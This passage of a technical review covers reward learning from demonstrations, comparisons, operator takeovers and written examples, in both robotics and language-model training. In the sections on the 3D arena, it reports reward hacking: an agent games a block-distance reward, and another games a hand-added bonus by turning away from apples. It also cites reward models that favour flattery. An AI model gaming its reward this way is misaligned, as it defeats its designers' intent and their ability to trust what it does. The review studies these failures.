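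In simulation, iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations for each task and tested the best and the worst. With the worst demonstration, ten questions with iterated correction were worth far more than 25 without it in the driving task, and about 20 in the moon-landing game. With the best, ten were worth about 20 in the driving task and 15 in the game. The researchers left iterated correction out of the robot study, so there is no evidence of how well it works on a real person's habits.

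### Misjudging the demonstrator

The odds of 9 to 1 came from an assumption about the operator, and several later studies examine what happens when such an assumption is wrong. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) find in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting the rationality coefficient too high does much more damage than setting it too low.

They prove part of this. If the demonstrator is perfect, the true reward remains one of the best explanations of the data whatever value of $\beta$ the algorithm assumes. If the demonstrator's choice is $g$ points worse than the best one, its probability under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta g}$. For a trip two points worse than the best, that limit is 0.14 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.0025 when it is 3. An algorithm that overrates the demonstrator by setting $\beta$ too high therefore treats a small lapse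 as strong evidence against the true reward.

In the warehouse, halving $\beta$ would have reduced the odds from 9:1 to 3:1 and the average number of answers from 7.5 to 5. If the operator was driving as well as possible, a low $\beta$ would mainly slow learning.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest measuring $\beta$ by giving people a known goal and fitting the coefficient to how far they fall short of it. The managers could ask the operator to drive as promptly as is safe. If he still drives slowly through the empty hall, his pace is weak evidence of what anyone wants. In one study, seven people steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls, and this calibration improved what the algorithm learned from their demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

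The same paper challenges the habit of starting with demonstrations. In simulation, a demonstration was more informative than a comparison when people were highly rational, but less informative when they were very noisy. A noisy demonstrator may do almost anything, while a well-chosen comparison limits the person to two relevant options. This result is consistent with the theorem on order, which compares two ways of using the same demonstrations, whereas Ghosal and colleagues ask whether to collect a demonstration or a comparison. A warehouse that already has its recordings should still use them first, with a suitably low $\beta$, and then spend people's time on whichever kind of feedback they give well.

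Habits cause systematic errors, though, and lowering $\beta$ only makes the algorithm less sure of the wrong conclusions it draws from them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or too much optimism, and inferred their rewards with a model that allowed only for random errors. The results were sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the original belief. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further ahead, and the model infers that the small reward is nearly as good.

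When the algorithm modeled the bias correctly, some biased people's behavior revealed more about their reward than perfectly rational behavior did. In a simulated traffic scene, drivers who planned well ahead merged in the same way whatever their preferences, so watching them revealed almost nothing about their reward. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed. Knowing the type of bias, without its exact strength, was often enough for the algorithm to beat the standard model.

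If the warehouse operator would drive slowly whatever the managers wanted, the correct model gives his slow trip the same probability under both hypotheses. The odds therefore stay even, and the comparisons have no error to correct. The 9 to 1 odds came entirely from wrongly assuming that he had chosen his speed to suit the managers.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a related mistake, being wrong about which options the person had. If a locked gate blocked the short aisle the whole time the operator worked there, an algorithm that doesn't account for the gate will infer that he avoided the aisle on purpose. In the most extreme case, a person's choice looks like the worst possible one under the true reward, and the algorithm's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. The paper also finds that some of these mistakes are less harmful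 than others, so designers may be able to err on the safer side.

### How accurate does the model need to be?

Any model of a warehouse operator will be imperfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, even a nearly correct model isn't good enough to infer the reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the one the algorithm infers. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the recorded actions.

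Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred weights. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The number $c$ measures how sharply the probability of the person's actions depends on the reward, and the bound holds only if $c$ is above zero.

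Hong and colleagues tested reward inference with ten people playing a moon-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers made their assumed model of human play more like these players. The test was fairly easy because the algorithm had to infer only the landing pad's position.

The bound doesn't help when the operator acts purely from habit. If he drives the same way whatever the reward, $c$ is zero and the right-hand side is unbounded. A better model of the operator could show at most that his speed is uninformative about the reward, so the managers would still have to say what they want.

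### Discarding part of the seed

In 2026, Merker and colleagues kept only the trustworthy part of the starting belief. Their software sorts features into those the demonstrator handled consistently, those the demonstrator neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the consistent features, returns to a flat prior for the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.

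Merker and colleagues tested this method on two simulated tasks with a robot arm, starting from ten simulated demonstrations that neglected one or two features. With the method, the robot did 13.0% better after five questions than one that kept its whole starting belief, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Keeping the flawed belief while choosing questions about the neglected features worked less well than resetting the belief.

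Resetting a belief can also discard good evidence. This happened when the software wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, and it then started from a worse position. A study with 12 people showed a clear benefit from the reset, but the researchers specified which feature had been neglected, so the software couldn't make that mistake. With the warehouse operator, it might make the opposite mistake and keep his slow pace, because its test for neglected features would probably miss a habit that never varies.

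### No one counted harm

None of these studies measured harm during learning. Bıyık and colleagues measured how close the learned weights were to the true ones and asked people to rate the finished robot. The studies of misjudged demonstrators measured either errors in the inferred reward or how well a policy would perform after learning. The robot that refused to approach its goal counts as a failure by these measures, even though it did no damage.

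DemPref's design should still prevent a lot of early harm. Christiano and colleagues' agent had to act at random to produce its first clips, whereas DemPref computes its clips from a model of how the robot moves, so no untrained policy has to explore. In the robot study, the final policy also trained in simulation. The safety comes partly from having such a model and a short list of features, and both may be unavailable for a busy warehouse.

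Asking the questions can still be dangerous, because if a real robot acts out both clips, the person can judge a dangerous path only after the robot has taken it. Choosing questions by information gain may even make this more likely, since people find it easy to choose between a safe path and a crash. The cost term in DemPref could include a penalty for dangerous clips, but Bıyık and colleagues used it to favour questions that are easier for people to interpret.

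For this reason, Merker and colleagues showed their participants clips of a simulated cart, which could drive into the shelf as often as the questions required. They considered using a real robot with a safety filter, but participants would then have seen only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained without examples of bad behaviour tends to score it too highly.

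## Operator data from 2019 on: safe runs, learned simulators and takeovers

A reward model needs examples of bad behaviour, but collecting them in the real world can cause damage, such as a cart smashing glass. ReQueST, a method Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2019, can get these examples from a learned simulator instead.

### How ReQueST works

First, a neural network trains on recorded runs until it can predict what happens after each action. In the warehouse, it would take a camera image and a steering command and predict the next image. The recordings don't need to include rewards, and the same simulator can be used for many later tasks.

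A reward model then sorts each step of behaviour into one of three classes: good, unsafe or neutral. The score of a step is

$$\hat R = \sum_{c} p(c)\,R_c$$

where $p(c)$ is the predicted probability that the step belongs to class $c$, and $R_c$ is a fixed score for that class. In a navigation test, Reddy and colleagues set these scores to 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe therefore scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the agent avoids it.

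To choose what to show the person, the algorithm searches for the imagined clip $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the clip according to the simulator. A large $\lambda$ keeps the clips realistic, and a small one allows stranger situations. $J$ measures how useful the person's answer is likely to be, and the algorithm makes one clip for each of four versions of it:

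- high predicted reward, which lets the person catch reward hacking
- low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger
- disagreement among several copies of the reward model
- difference from the clips the person has already labelled

The person labels every step of these clips, the reward model retrains, and this repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent then uses the simulator and the finished reward model to plan its real actions. In the warehouse, an early high-scoring clip might show the cart cutting the corner by the glassware. A manager could label that move unsafe before any real cart had tried it.

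Reddy and colleagues do not use comparisons as labels, though they note that comparisons would also work. The bigger difference from online preference learning is that they collect all the feedback before deployment.

### A trap the agent never visited

In the navigation test, a dot moved around a square and had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training, the dot started in the corner far from the trap. In the final test, it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap, and had to get around it.

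ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected clips by moving the dot in the training environment, one with a reward-seeking policy and one at random. They rarely came near the trap and learned nothing about it. Their agents failed 75% of the time.

All the reward models started from a few demonstrations, none of which showed the trap. The demonstrations showed neutral positions near the start and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. From these, the reward model wrongly predicted that continuing past the goal would also be good. ReQueST's first high-reward clips therefore showed the far corner. The simulated user labelled it neutral, which corrected the error before it could do harm.

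However, the test was easy in several ways. The user was a program with access to the true reward. The researchers wrote the simulator by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, so a clip could put the dot anywhere in a single step. They had designed the task so that this setting would work and realistic clips would fail. The test therefore shows that asking about unvisited places is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned simulator can depict them. When the dot started in the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

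A car-racing game was a harder test, and its simulator was learned from images of random driving. Here realistic clips worked best. Leaving out the low-reward clips hurt performance most, because the car seldom went off the road in the other clips.

The demonstrator in this game was slow and cautious, much like the warehouse operator, but the final agent drove faster and covered more new road. The agent could do this because the simulated user had labelled the demonstrations step by step. Automatic labels would have marked slow steps as better than fast ones, and nothing in this data did so.

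### The 3D test with human contractors

Random driving is dangerous, so a physical machine would need a safer source of recordings. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the random driving and the simulated user with people. Their agent saw a 3D arena through a low-resolution camera and had to eat three apples by walking up to them. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

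| Data | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 recordings of people exploring | 20 contractors | 160 hours |
| Feedback on 500 clips of random imagined behaviour | 1 contractor | 8 hours |
| Feedback on 200 clips with very high or very low predicted reward | 1 contractor | 2 hours |

The 170 hours are nearly 20 times the human time in the largest Atari budget of 2018, and almost all of it went into the simulator. The simulator's predictions kept improving with more recordings, but the agent stopped benefiting from extra feedback after about 250 clips.

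Contractors gave feedback by drawing *reward sketches*, curves that rate a clip at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The sketches were much more informative than labels marking steps as good, unsafe or neutral. With those labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

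Rahtz and colleagues compared their ReQueST agent with a standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true reward for apples and a penalty for falls. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but it first fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average and committed 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts. An agent moving at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its attempts.

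The contractors caused every fall during ReQueST's training while making their recordings. The agent made very few errors once deployed. Rahtz and colleagues hadn't tried hard to prevent the contractors' mistakes, and they suggest that giving contractors incentives to be careful could bring the number of falls close to zero.

This is some of the best evidence that operator data can reduce early harm, because the researchers counted unsafe acts from the first recording onwards. But they did not test an agent cloned from the same recordings. Some of the reduction may have come from having people act first, in which case a clone might have achieved it too.

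The count also leaves out failures that happened while the reward model was being tuned. The researchers chose its settings by trying agents in the actual arena, because errors on held-out reward sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in the real world. A warehouse that tuned its cart this way would have to bear the failures of the rejected versions.

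### Learning danger from safe recordings

Since some of the recordings contained falls, Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording with an unsafe act, trained a new simulator on the rest, and collected new sketches of its clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so it could learn to avoid falls without any in the simulator's training data. Falls had still happened during the original recording, but the result suggests that recordings from perfectly careful people would have been enough.

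This worked because people can recognise danger before it causes harm. A clip of the agent near the edge was enough for a contractor to give it the lowest rating. But some tasks have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the robot lets go.

The contractors were also unusual operators because they were instructed to stay safe, go everywhere, look at everything from many angles and avoid concentrating on the apples. Ordinary delivery records would contain hardly any of this variety, so a warehouse would probably have to pay someone to drive slowly down the short aisle and up to the glassware, stopping well before touching it.

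### Moving the blocks, and a bonus that backfired

In a second version of the arena, two red blocks carried the reward signal, and touching them counted as unsafe. The standard agent read its reward from the distance between them. It learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the attempt, and it barely did the task.

Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward came from the contractors' sketches, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. It still committed more unsafe acts here than in the arena without walls, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

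ReQueST did not fully remove reward hacking. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. To get the agent to eat the apple, Rahtz and colleagues added a rule by hand. The agent earned a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 within 15 steps, which normally meant that an apple had just vanished.

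The agent sometimes found another way to make the prediction fall. It approached an apple, turned sharply away, then looked back and did it again. Better sketches from the contractors could not have prevented this, because the rule was at fault. A reward model with a memory of earlier images might not have needed the rule, since it could have detected that an apple had disappeared.

### How far simulators have come

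The 2022 simulator was too slow and too blurry for a real cart. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Planning for a 15-second attempt took about 15 minutes on 50 computers.

Image quality has since improved greatly. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a video model to predict how a two-armed robot would behave, including in scenes edited to expose unsafe behaviour. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of the robot's policy, and found that the simulator could predict which versions would do better.

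Such a simulator could replace some of the dangerous trials that Rahtz and colleagues needed to choose their settings. But ranking policies correctly is easier than predicting how often a policy will break something. The team used the video model to evaluate policies, whereas ReQueST also uses its simulator to train the reward model.

### Disengagements on the pavement

Companies that test self-driving machines already record *disengagements*, the moments when a person monitoring the machine switches off its automatic control. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used them to teach a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person walking behind the robot with a remote control took over when it hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to, and then put it back on the pavement.

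The researchers recorded 1,926 disengagements over six hours and 17.4 kilometres, an average of one every nine metres. They trained a network to predict, from a camera image, the probability of a disengagement at each point in a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot then considers thousands of possible sequences and follows one whose predicted probabilities have a low total.

On 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a behavioural clone and 2.0 metres for another reinforcement learning method. That works out at about 26 disengagements over the whole test, compared with 172 for the clone.

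The clone was a weak baseline, though, because much of its training data came from the robot's own driving, with the last two metres before each disengagement removed. A clone of a skilled human driver might have done better.

Kahn and colleagues also had the robot drive 1.3 kilometres of new pavement, trained it on that drive and sent it down the same stretch again. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101 to 218 metres. This is encouraging, but the counts are small, falling from about 13 disengagements to six, and the robot had just seen the route.

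Disengagements are a better measure of harm than task success, but they don't distinguish minor errors from collisions. The researchers did not report collisions separately, so turning into an empty driveway counts the same as hitting a parked bicycle. The method also needs failures to learn from. It started with an untrained network, and training it took 1,926 disengagements. A company with old test records already has failures to learn from, and could use them to make the next machine safer from the start.

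Disengagements don't specify the whole task either. The pavement robot couldn't avoid them by standing still because it controlled only its direction, but a warehouse cart that also controlled its speed could.

### Teleoperated runs first, takeovers afterwards

Robot arms now often learn in two stages. A person first operates the arm remotely to record the task, and a policy trains on these recordings. The arm then practises on its own while a person watches and takes over when necessary. Most recent systems learn from these corrections and from whether the task succeeded, rather than from comparisons of clips. Cao and colleagues use comparisons, but they trained their policies in simulation and measured only success on a physical arm.

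In the robot trials of *UniIntervene++* (2026), people mostly had to take over during early exploration, when the immature policy could enter unsafe states. This supports the idea that harm is most likely at the start, at least when someone is there to prevent the worst of it.

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) started with 120 teleoperated runs of an arm fitting an eight-sided block into a matching hole. The policy trained on these runs could not do the task. After four rounds of practice, with three supervised attempts in each, it succeeded 80% of the time. On the physical arm, they measured only task success, so it isn't known how often the arm jammed the block or hit the box.

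Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, got closer to measuring harm. They trained a robot hand with 16 joints, starting from 15 to 30 teleoperated runs per task. The policy copied from these runs stays fixed, and a second network learns small corrections to its actions. An operator takes over by pressing a foot pedal. A model learns from the pedal records to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step, and the second network learns to avoid actions that make a takeover likely.

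By the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps, compared with 11.3% for a similar system without the predictive model. Yin and colleagues then disabled the pedal and tested the finished policies. Over 130 trials on five tasks, the copied policy failed 60 times, the system without the predictive model 37 times and the full system 8 times. These counts include timeouts as well as dropped objects and movements out of bounds, so not every failure was an accident.

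Predicting takeovers did not help at the very beginning. On the drawer task it briefly made matters slightly worse, probably because the model had been trained on too few takeovers to predict them well. Any method that has to learn about danger from its own supervised mistakes has this weakness in preventing early harm. Takeover records from an earlier machine might remove the delay, though Yin and colleagues didn't test that.

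Other recent systems try to reduce the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene* (2026) hands some takeovers to a learned recovery policy. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that intervenes automatically. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10 to 20 demonstrations, then gives the robot extra reward for corrected actions. Several of the comparisons in these papers are with HIL-SERL, an earlier system that learns from demonstrations and takeovers.

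| Study | Measured while the robot learned | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene* | 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL | 8.6% higher on average than HIL-SERL |
| *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* | Automatic interventions became rarer | Reached 100% at least as fast as HIL-SERL in five of six tasks |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Almost 30% less human effort than other methods | 10% to 50% higher than other methods |

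None of these figures measures collisions or damage. Fewer interventions may mean that the robot was safer or that the supervisor expected less of it. If a program intervenes whenever the robot departs from a demonstration, the count measures those departures instead. *One Demonstration Is Enough* treats the decline in interventions as a sign that the policy is getting closer to the demonstrated behaviour. By that standard, a cart that found a better route than the operator's might look worse than one that copied the operator.

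### What careful operators leave out

Safer operators produce records with less information about danger. If the warehouse operator never went near the glassware, a simulator trained on his runs has no data on what a collision looks like. It might show the cart passing through the shelf unharmed, and a manager watching that clip could not give sensible feedback. Rahtz and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when their simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places because the red blocks were out of view at the start of an attempt.

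Takeovers cut records short in a similar way. Suppose the operator supervises the cart and takes over every time it turns into the short aisle. The records will contain many takeovers at the entrance and no complete trips, so they can't show whether the cart would have driven through without trouble. A model trained to avoid takeovers will keep the cart out of the aisle.

Recordings made for exploration can fill the first gap. The managers would have to fill the second by occasionally letting the cart continue under controlled conditions, perhaps with empty boxes instead of the glassware.

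### Whose caution is it?

A takeover records a decision by a particular person, who may have been nervous or tired. Yin and colleagues therefore keep predicted takeovers out of the reward and use the prediction only as an extra influence on the policy. If each likely takeover reduced the reward, the penalty would spread back to every action that led to it, and the operator's habits would change what counts as good behaviour.

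This limits the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose two operators share the supervision equally, and at half a metre from the shelf one always takes over and the other never does. The model then predicts a takeover with probability 0.5. The published settings give a predicted takeover a weight of 0.4, so the penalty is 0.2, which is 20 times the penalty for an ordinary step. That pushes the cart away from a position that one operator considers safe. Yin and colleagues say that the model may need recalibrating for a more or less cautious operator. Their tests used one operator, who followed a fixed rule but knew which system was being trained.

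The corrections also vary in quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people who supervised simulated robot arms in 24 training runs. Their corrections were worse than their full demonstrations and often differed from what the trained robot did. A person might grasp an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right, though either could work. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples.

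A takeover can jolt the robot. If the operator's glove is open while the robot's hand is closed around an object, the robot would drop the object if it immediately matched the glove. Yin and colleagues prevent this by starting from the robot's current hand position and adding only the movements the operator makes after taking over.

Giving a bonus for corrections could also teach a cart to steer at the glass to get corrected, because ordinary reinforcement learning would pass the bonus back to the actions before the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a second estimate of future reward that ignores the bonus. When they removed this safeguard in simulation, larger bonuses led to worse performance.

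### Why silence isn't approval

If a person watches and does nothing, it is tempting to conclude that they approve. Korkmaz and Bıyık use this as evidence, but with a model of when people take over:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{robot}} - c\big)$$

$Q_{\text{human}}$ is the value of what the person would do, $Q_{\text{robot}}$ is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1. The person acts on an expectation because they can't be shown every movement in advance, but in the blocking experiment of 2017 the overseer saw each proposed action beforehand.

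How much can be inferred from the operator's silence depends heavily on the effort of taking over. Say the cart is either driving as well as the operator could, or driving so slowly that he could do one point better. If taking over requires no effort, he stays silent with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so a silent step favours good driving by about 3 to 1. If he has to get up and walk to the controls, an effort of $c = 2$, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.84, and silence favours good driving by only 1.16 to 1.

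Small errors in $c$ therefore add up quickly. If the steps are independent and $c$ is 2, ten silent steps favour good driving by 4.5 to 1, but an algorithm that wrongly assumes zero effort would calculate odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The designer sets $c$ for each task, and a high value would be wise if taking over is inconvenient.

In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network did. But its predictions are based only on the current situation, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before stepping in. They also assume that people know what the robot is about to do, which isn't true of an operator who wrongly expects the cart to turn and so takes over too late.

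Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings suggest that timing is a serious problem for such models. Single bad actions did not explain when people took over. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, so an algorithm that attributes a takeover to the latest action may pick the wrong one. However, the robots were simulated, and a stalled arm was probably the worst thing that could happen. People watching a real cart approach glass would presumably take over without waiting for it to stall.

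Operators sometimes don't take over because they have been told not to. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected learning. It recommends that operators guide the robot through the first three to five attempts, but later let it explore until time runs out, even if it is failing. After five failures in a row, they should demonstrate the whole task again. The paper notes that operators can't follow this procedure strictly. In records made this way, a long stretch without a takeover may contain only failure.

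Yin and colleagues told their operator to take over only for imminent boundary violations and for dropped or slipping objects, so the operator let slow or clumsy movements continue. The people studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues often took over because the robot was slow. Pooling the two sets of records would give different problems the same label. Before using such data to seed a reward model, the warehouse's managers would need to know what they had told the operators to tolerate.

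## Language models since 2022: written examples before preference training

Companies that build chatbots seed their models much as robot researchers do, but with written answers instead of teleoperated runs. The policy is the language model, which reads a *prompt*, such as a customer's question, and writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model first learns to predict huge amounts of internet text, a stage called *pretraining*. It then learns to copy example answers written by people. This is behavioural cloning, which people who work on language models call *supervised fine-tuning*.

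Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking gives 6 to 36 comparisons, and a reward model trained on these with the Bradley–Terry formula.
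3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the imitating model to raise its predicted reward on about 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for moving away from the imitating model.

The largest finished model beat the largest model trained only on the written examples in about 73% of comparisons.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on which model the reward model was built from. The main text describes it as the model trained to imitate the written examples, with its last layer replaced. According to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from the imitating model gave similar results. The written examples therefore probably did not affect the final reward model's starting weights. They still influenced it, because most of the answers that people compared came from models trained on them.

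### What changed by 2026

Researchers still build reward models from models trained to imitate written examples. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared starting points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and found that every version trained further after pretraining beat the one that was only pretrained. Skills from the further training seemed to carry over to the reward model. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), every reward model starts from an imitation-trained model and trains on only 219 to 254 comparisons, in six or seven updates. After so little training, most of what the reward model has learned must come from its starting weights.

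Some recent developers keep the imitation stage but no longer train a separate reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, so it needs no learned reward. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also judges its own answers on tasks that are hard to check, using written marking criteria and a small number of human annotations. A habit picked up during imitation could then affect both the answer and its score. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a ready-made open reward model and no new human labels. Its training therefore carries over whatever habits other people's examples and comparisons left in that reward model, although it adds a penalty for length.

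### Three ways for a habit to get in

Suppose the warehouse opens a chat assistant for customers who want to know where their parcels are. The staff write the example answers, nine in ten of which begin with a long apology. Most customers would rather have only the delivery time.

The habit of apologising first enters through the policy, which starts out apologising as often as the staff do. The penalty for departing from the imitating model then discourages change, but this effect was weak in InstructGPT. The penalty coefficient was 0.02, so a policy that never apologised would lose 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points of reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that loss is offset if people prefer the answer without an apology just over 51% of the time. A habit without exceptions is harder to remove, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes writes. If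 the model left out the apology once in a million answers, InstructGPT's 256,000 training episodes would probably not include any answers without it.

The examples also determine which answers people compare. This often helps. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama model with no examples of the required format produced uniformly poor answers, so ranking them gave only noise. But if the examples lead the model to apologize in every answer, comparing its answers can't show that people dislike the apologies.

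The opposite problem arises when apologies accompany something good, for instance because the most careful staff also apologise most. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that when a model's better answers share an irrelevant habit, comparisons can lead the reward model to favour that habit, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it. Similar biases are common in finished reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found biases involving length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular models. Their measurements don't show how much of this came from written examples.

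Finally, the habit can enter through the reward model's starting weights. Replacing the last layer removes the part that predicts the next token, but training on the staff's answers has already shaped the layers beneath it, and the new layer computes its scores from their output.

### Measuring what the starting weights leave behind

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this inheritance by having reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer with the same preference data favoured "Freedom".

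To find out how long such differences last, the researchers trained pairs of reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, then narrowed, but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained for a third family, Qwen.

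These differences were already present in the pretrained models, so they came from internet text, not from example answers. A direct test of demonstration bias would train two copies of one pretrained model on examples by different writers and build a reward model from each. 100,000 comparisons is a lot of data to use for correcting a starting point, and most companies that want a chat assistant for parcels will have far fewer.

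### Learning the reward from both kinds of data

In the standard sequence, the reward model trains only on comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes what the written examples reveal about people's preferences. Their method looks for reward weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$L(\theta) = w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(R_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi L_3(\pi; R_\theta)$$

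$L_2$ is the usual Bradley–Terry fit to the comparisons. $L_3$ is the policy's expected reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from an initial policy. $L_1$ is the new term. It is the log-probability of the written examples under $\pi_\theta$, the best policy for the current reward. A good reward model therefore has to predict people's choices, and the policy that maximizes its reward under the penalty has to give the written examples high probability. The weight $w_1$ sets how much the examples count.

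$L_1$ looks expensive to improve, because every change in the reward changes the best policy. Li and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, its gradient is simply

$$\nabla L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{examples}}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau')\big]$$

In other words, the algorithm raises the scores of the written examples and lowers the scores of what the model writes. It repeats these steps:

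1. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning against the current reward model.
2. Draw a written example, an answer from the current policy, and a human comparison.
3. Raise the example's score and lower the policy's, weighted by $w_1$. Also widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, by more if the person's choice was surprising.

The method uses the current policy in place of the best one, which would take too long to find. Li and colleagues prove that the process still converges under smoothness assumptions, though not necessarily to the best possible reward.

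### Why combining the data might help

In a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers, Li and colleagues show that standard training produces a policy for the sum of two rewards, one implied by the examples and one learned from comparisons. But neither kind of data can reduce the noise in the other.

Suppose two answers are equally good. Writers chose each one 50 times in their examples, but ten comparisons happened to split six to four in favor of the first. Standard training gives the first answer a probability of 60%, because the examples favor neither answer and so do not correct the noise in the comparisons. The joint method pools the data and gives it (50 + 6)/110, or about 51%.

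### Results

Li and colleagues first tested small Pythia language models on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a separate reward model to score their responses. With 10,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 1.167 after joint training and 0.710 after standard training. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.190 and 0.896. The advantage shrank with more comparisons, which suggests that the examples were partly making up for a shortage of comparisons.

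They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 208,000 examples and 61,100 comparisons. It averaged 64.75% on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The model it started from, trained by imitation, averaged 59.46%, and a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, averaged 63.19%. The reward model's score on the original RewardBench also rose, from 71.15% to 72.63%. All of that gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, while the average over the chat and safety categories fell slightly.

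These tests provide little evidence about bad habits, because the examples were unusually good. In the Pythia tests, the examples were model-written answers that had already won a comparison. In tests on three simulated robots, they came from a program trained on the true reward, while the comparisons used only weaker behaviour. The demonstrations therefore contained information about good behaviour that the comparisons lacked.

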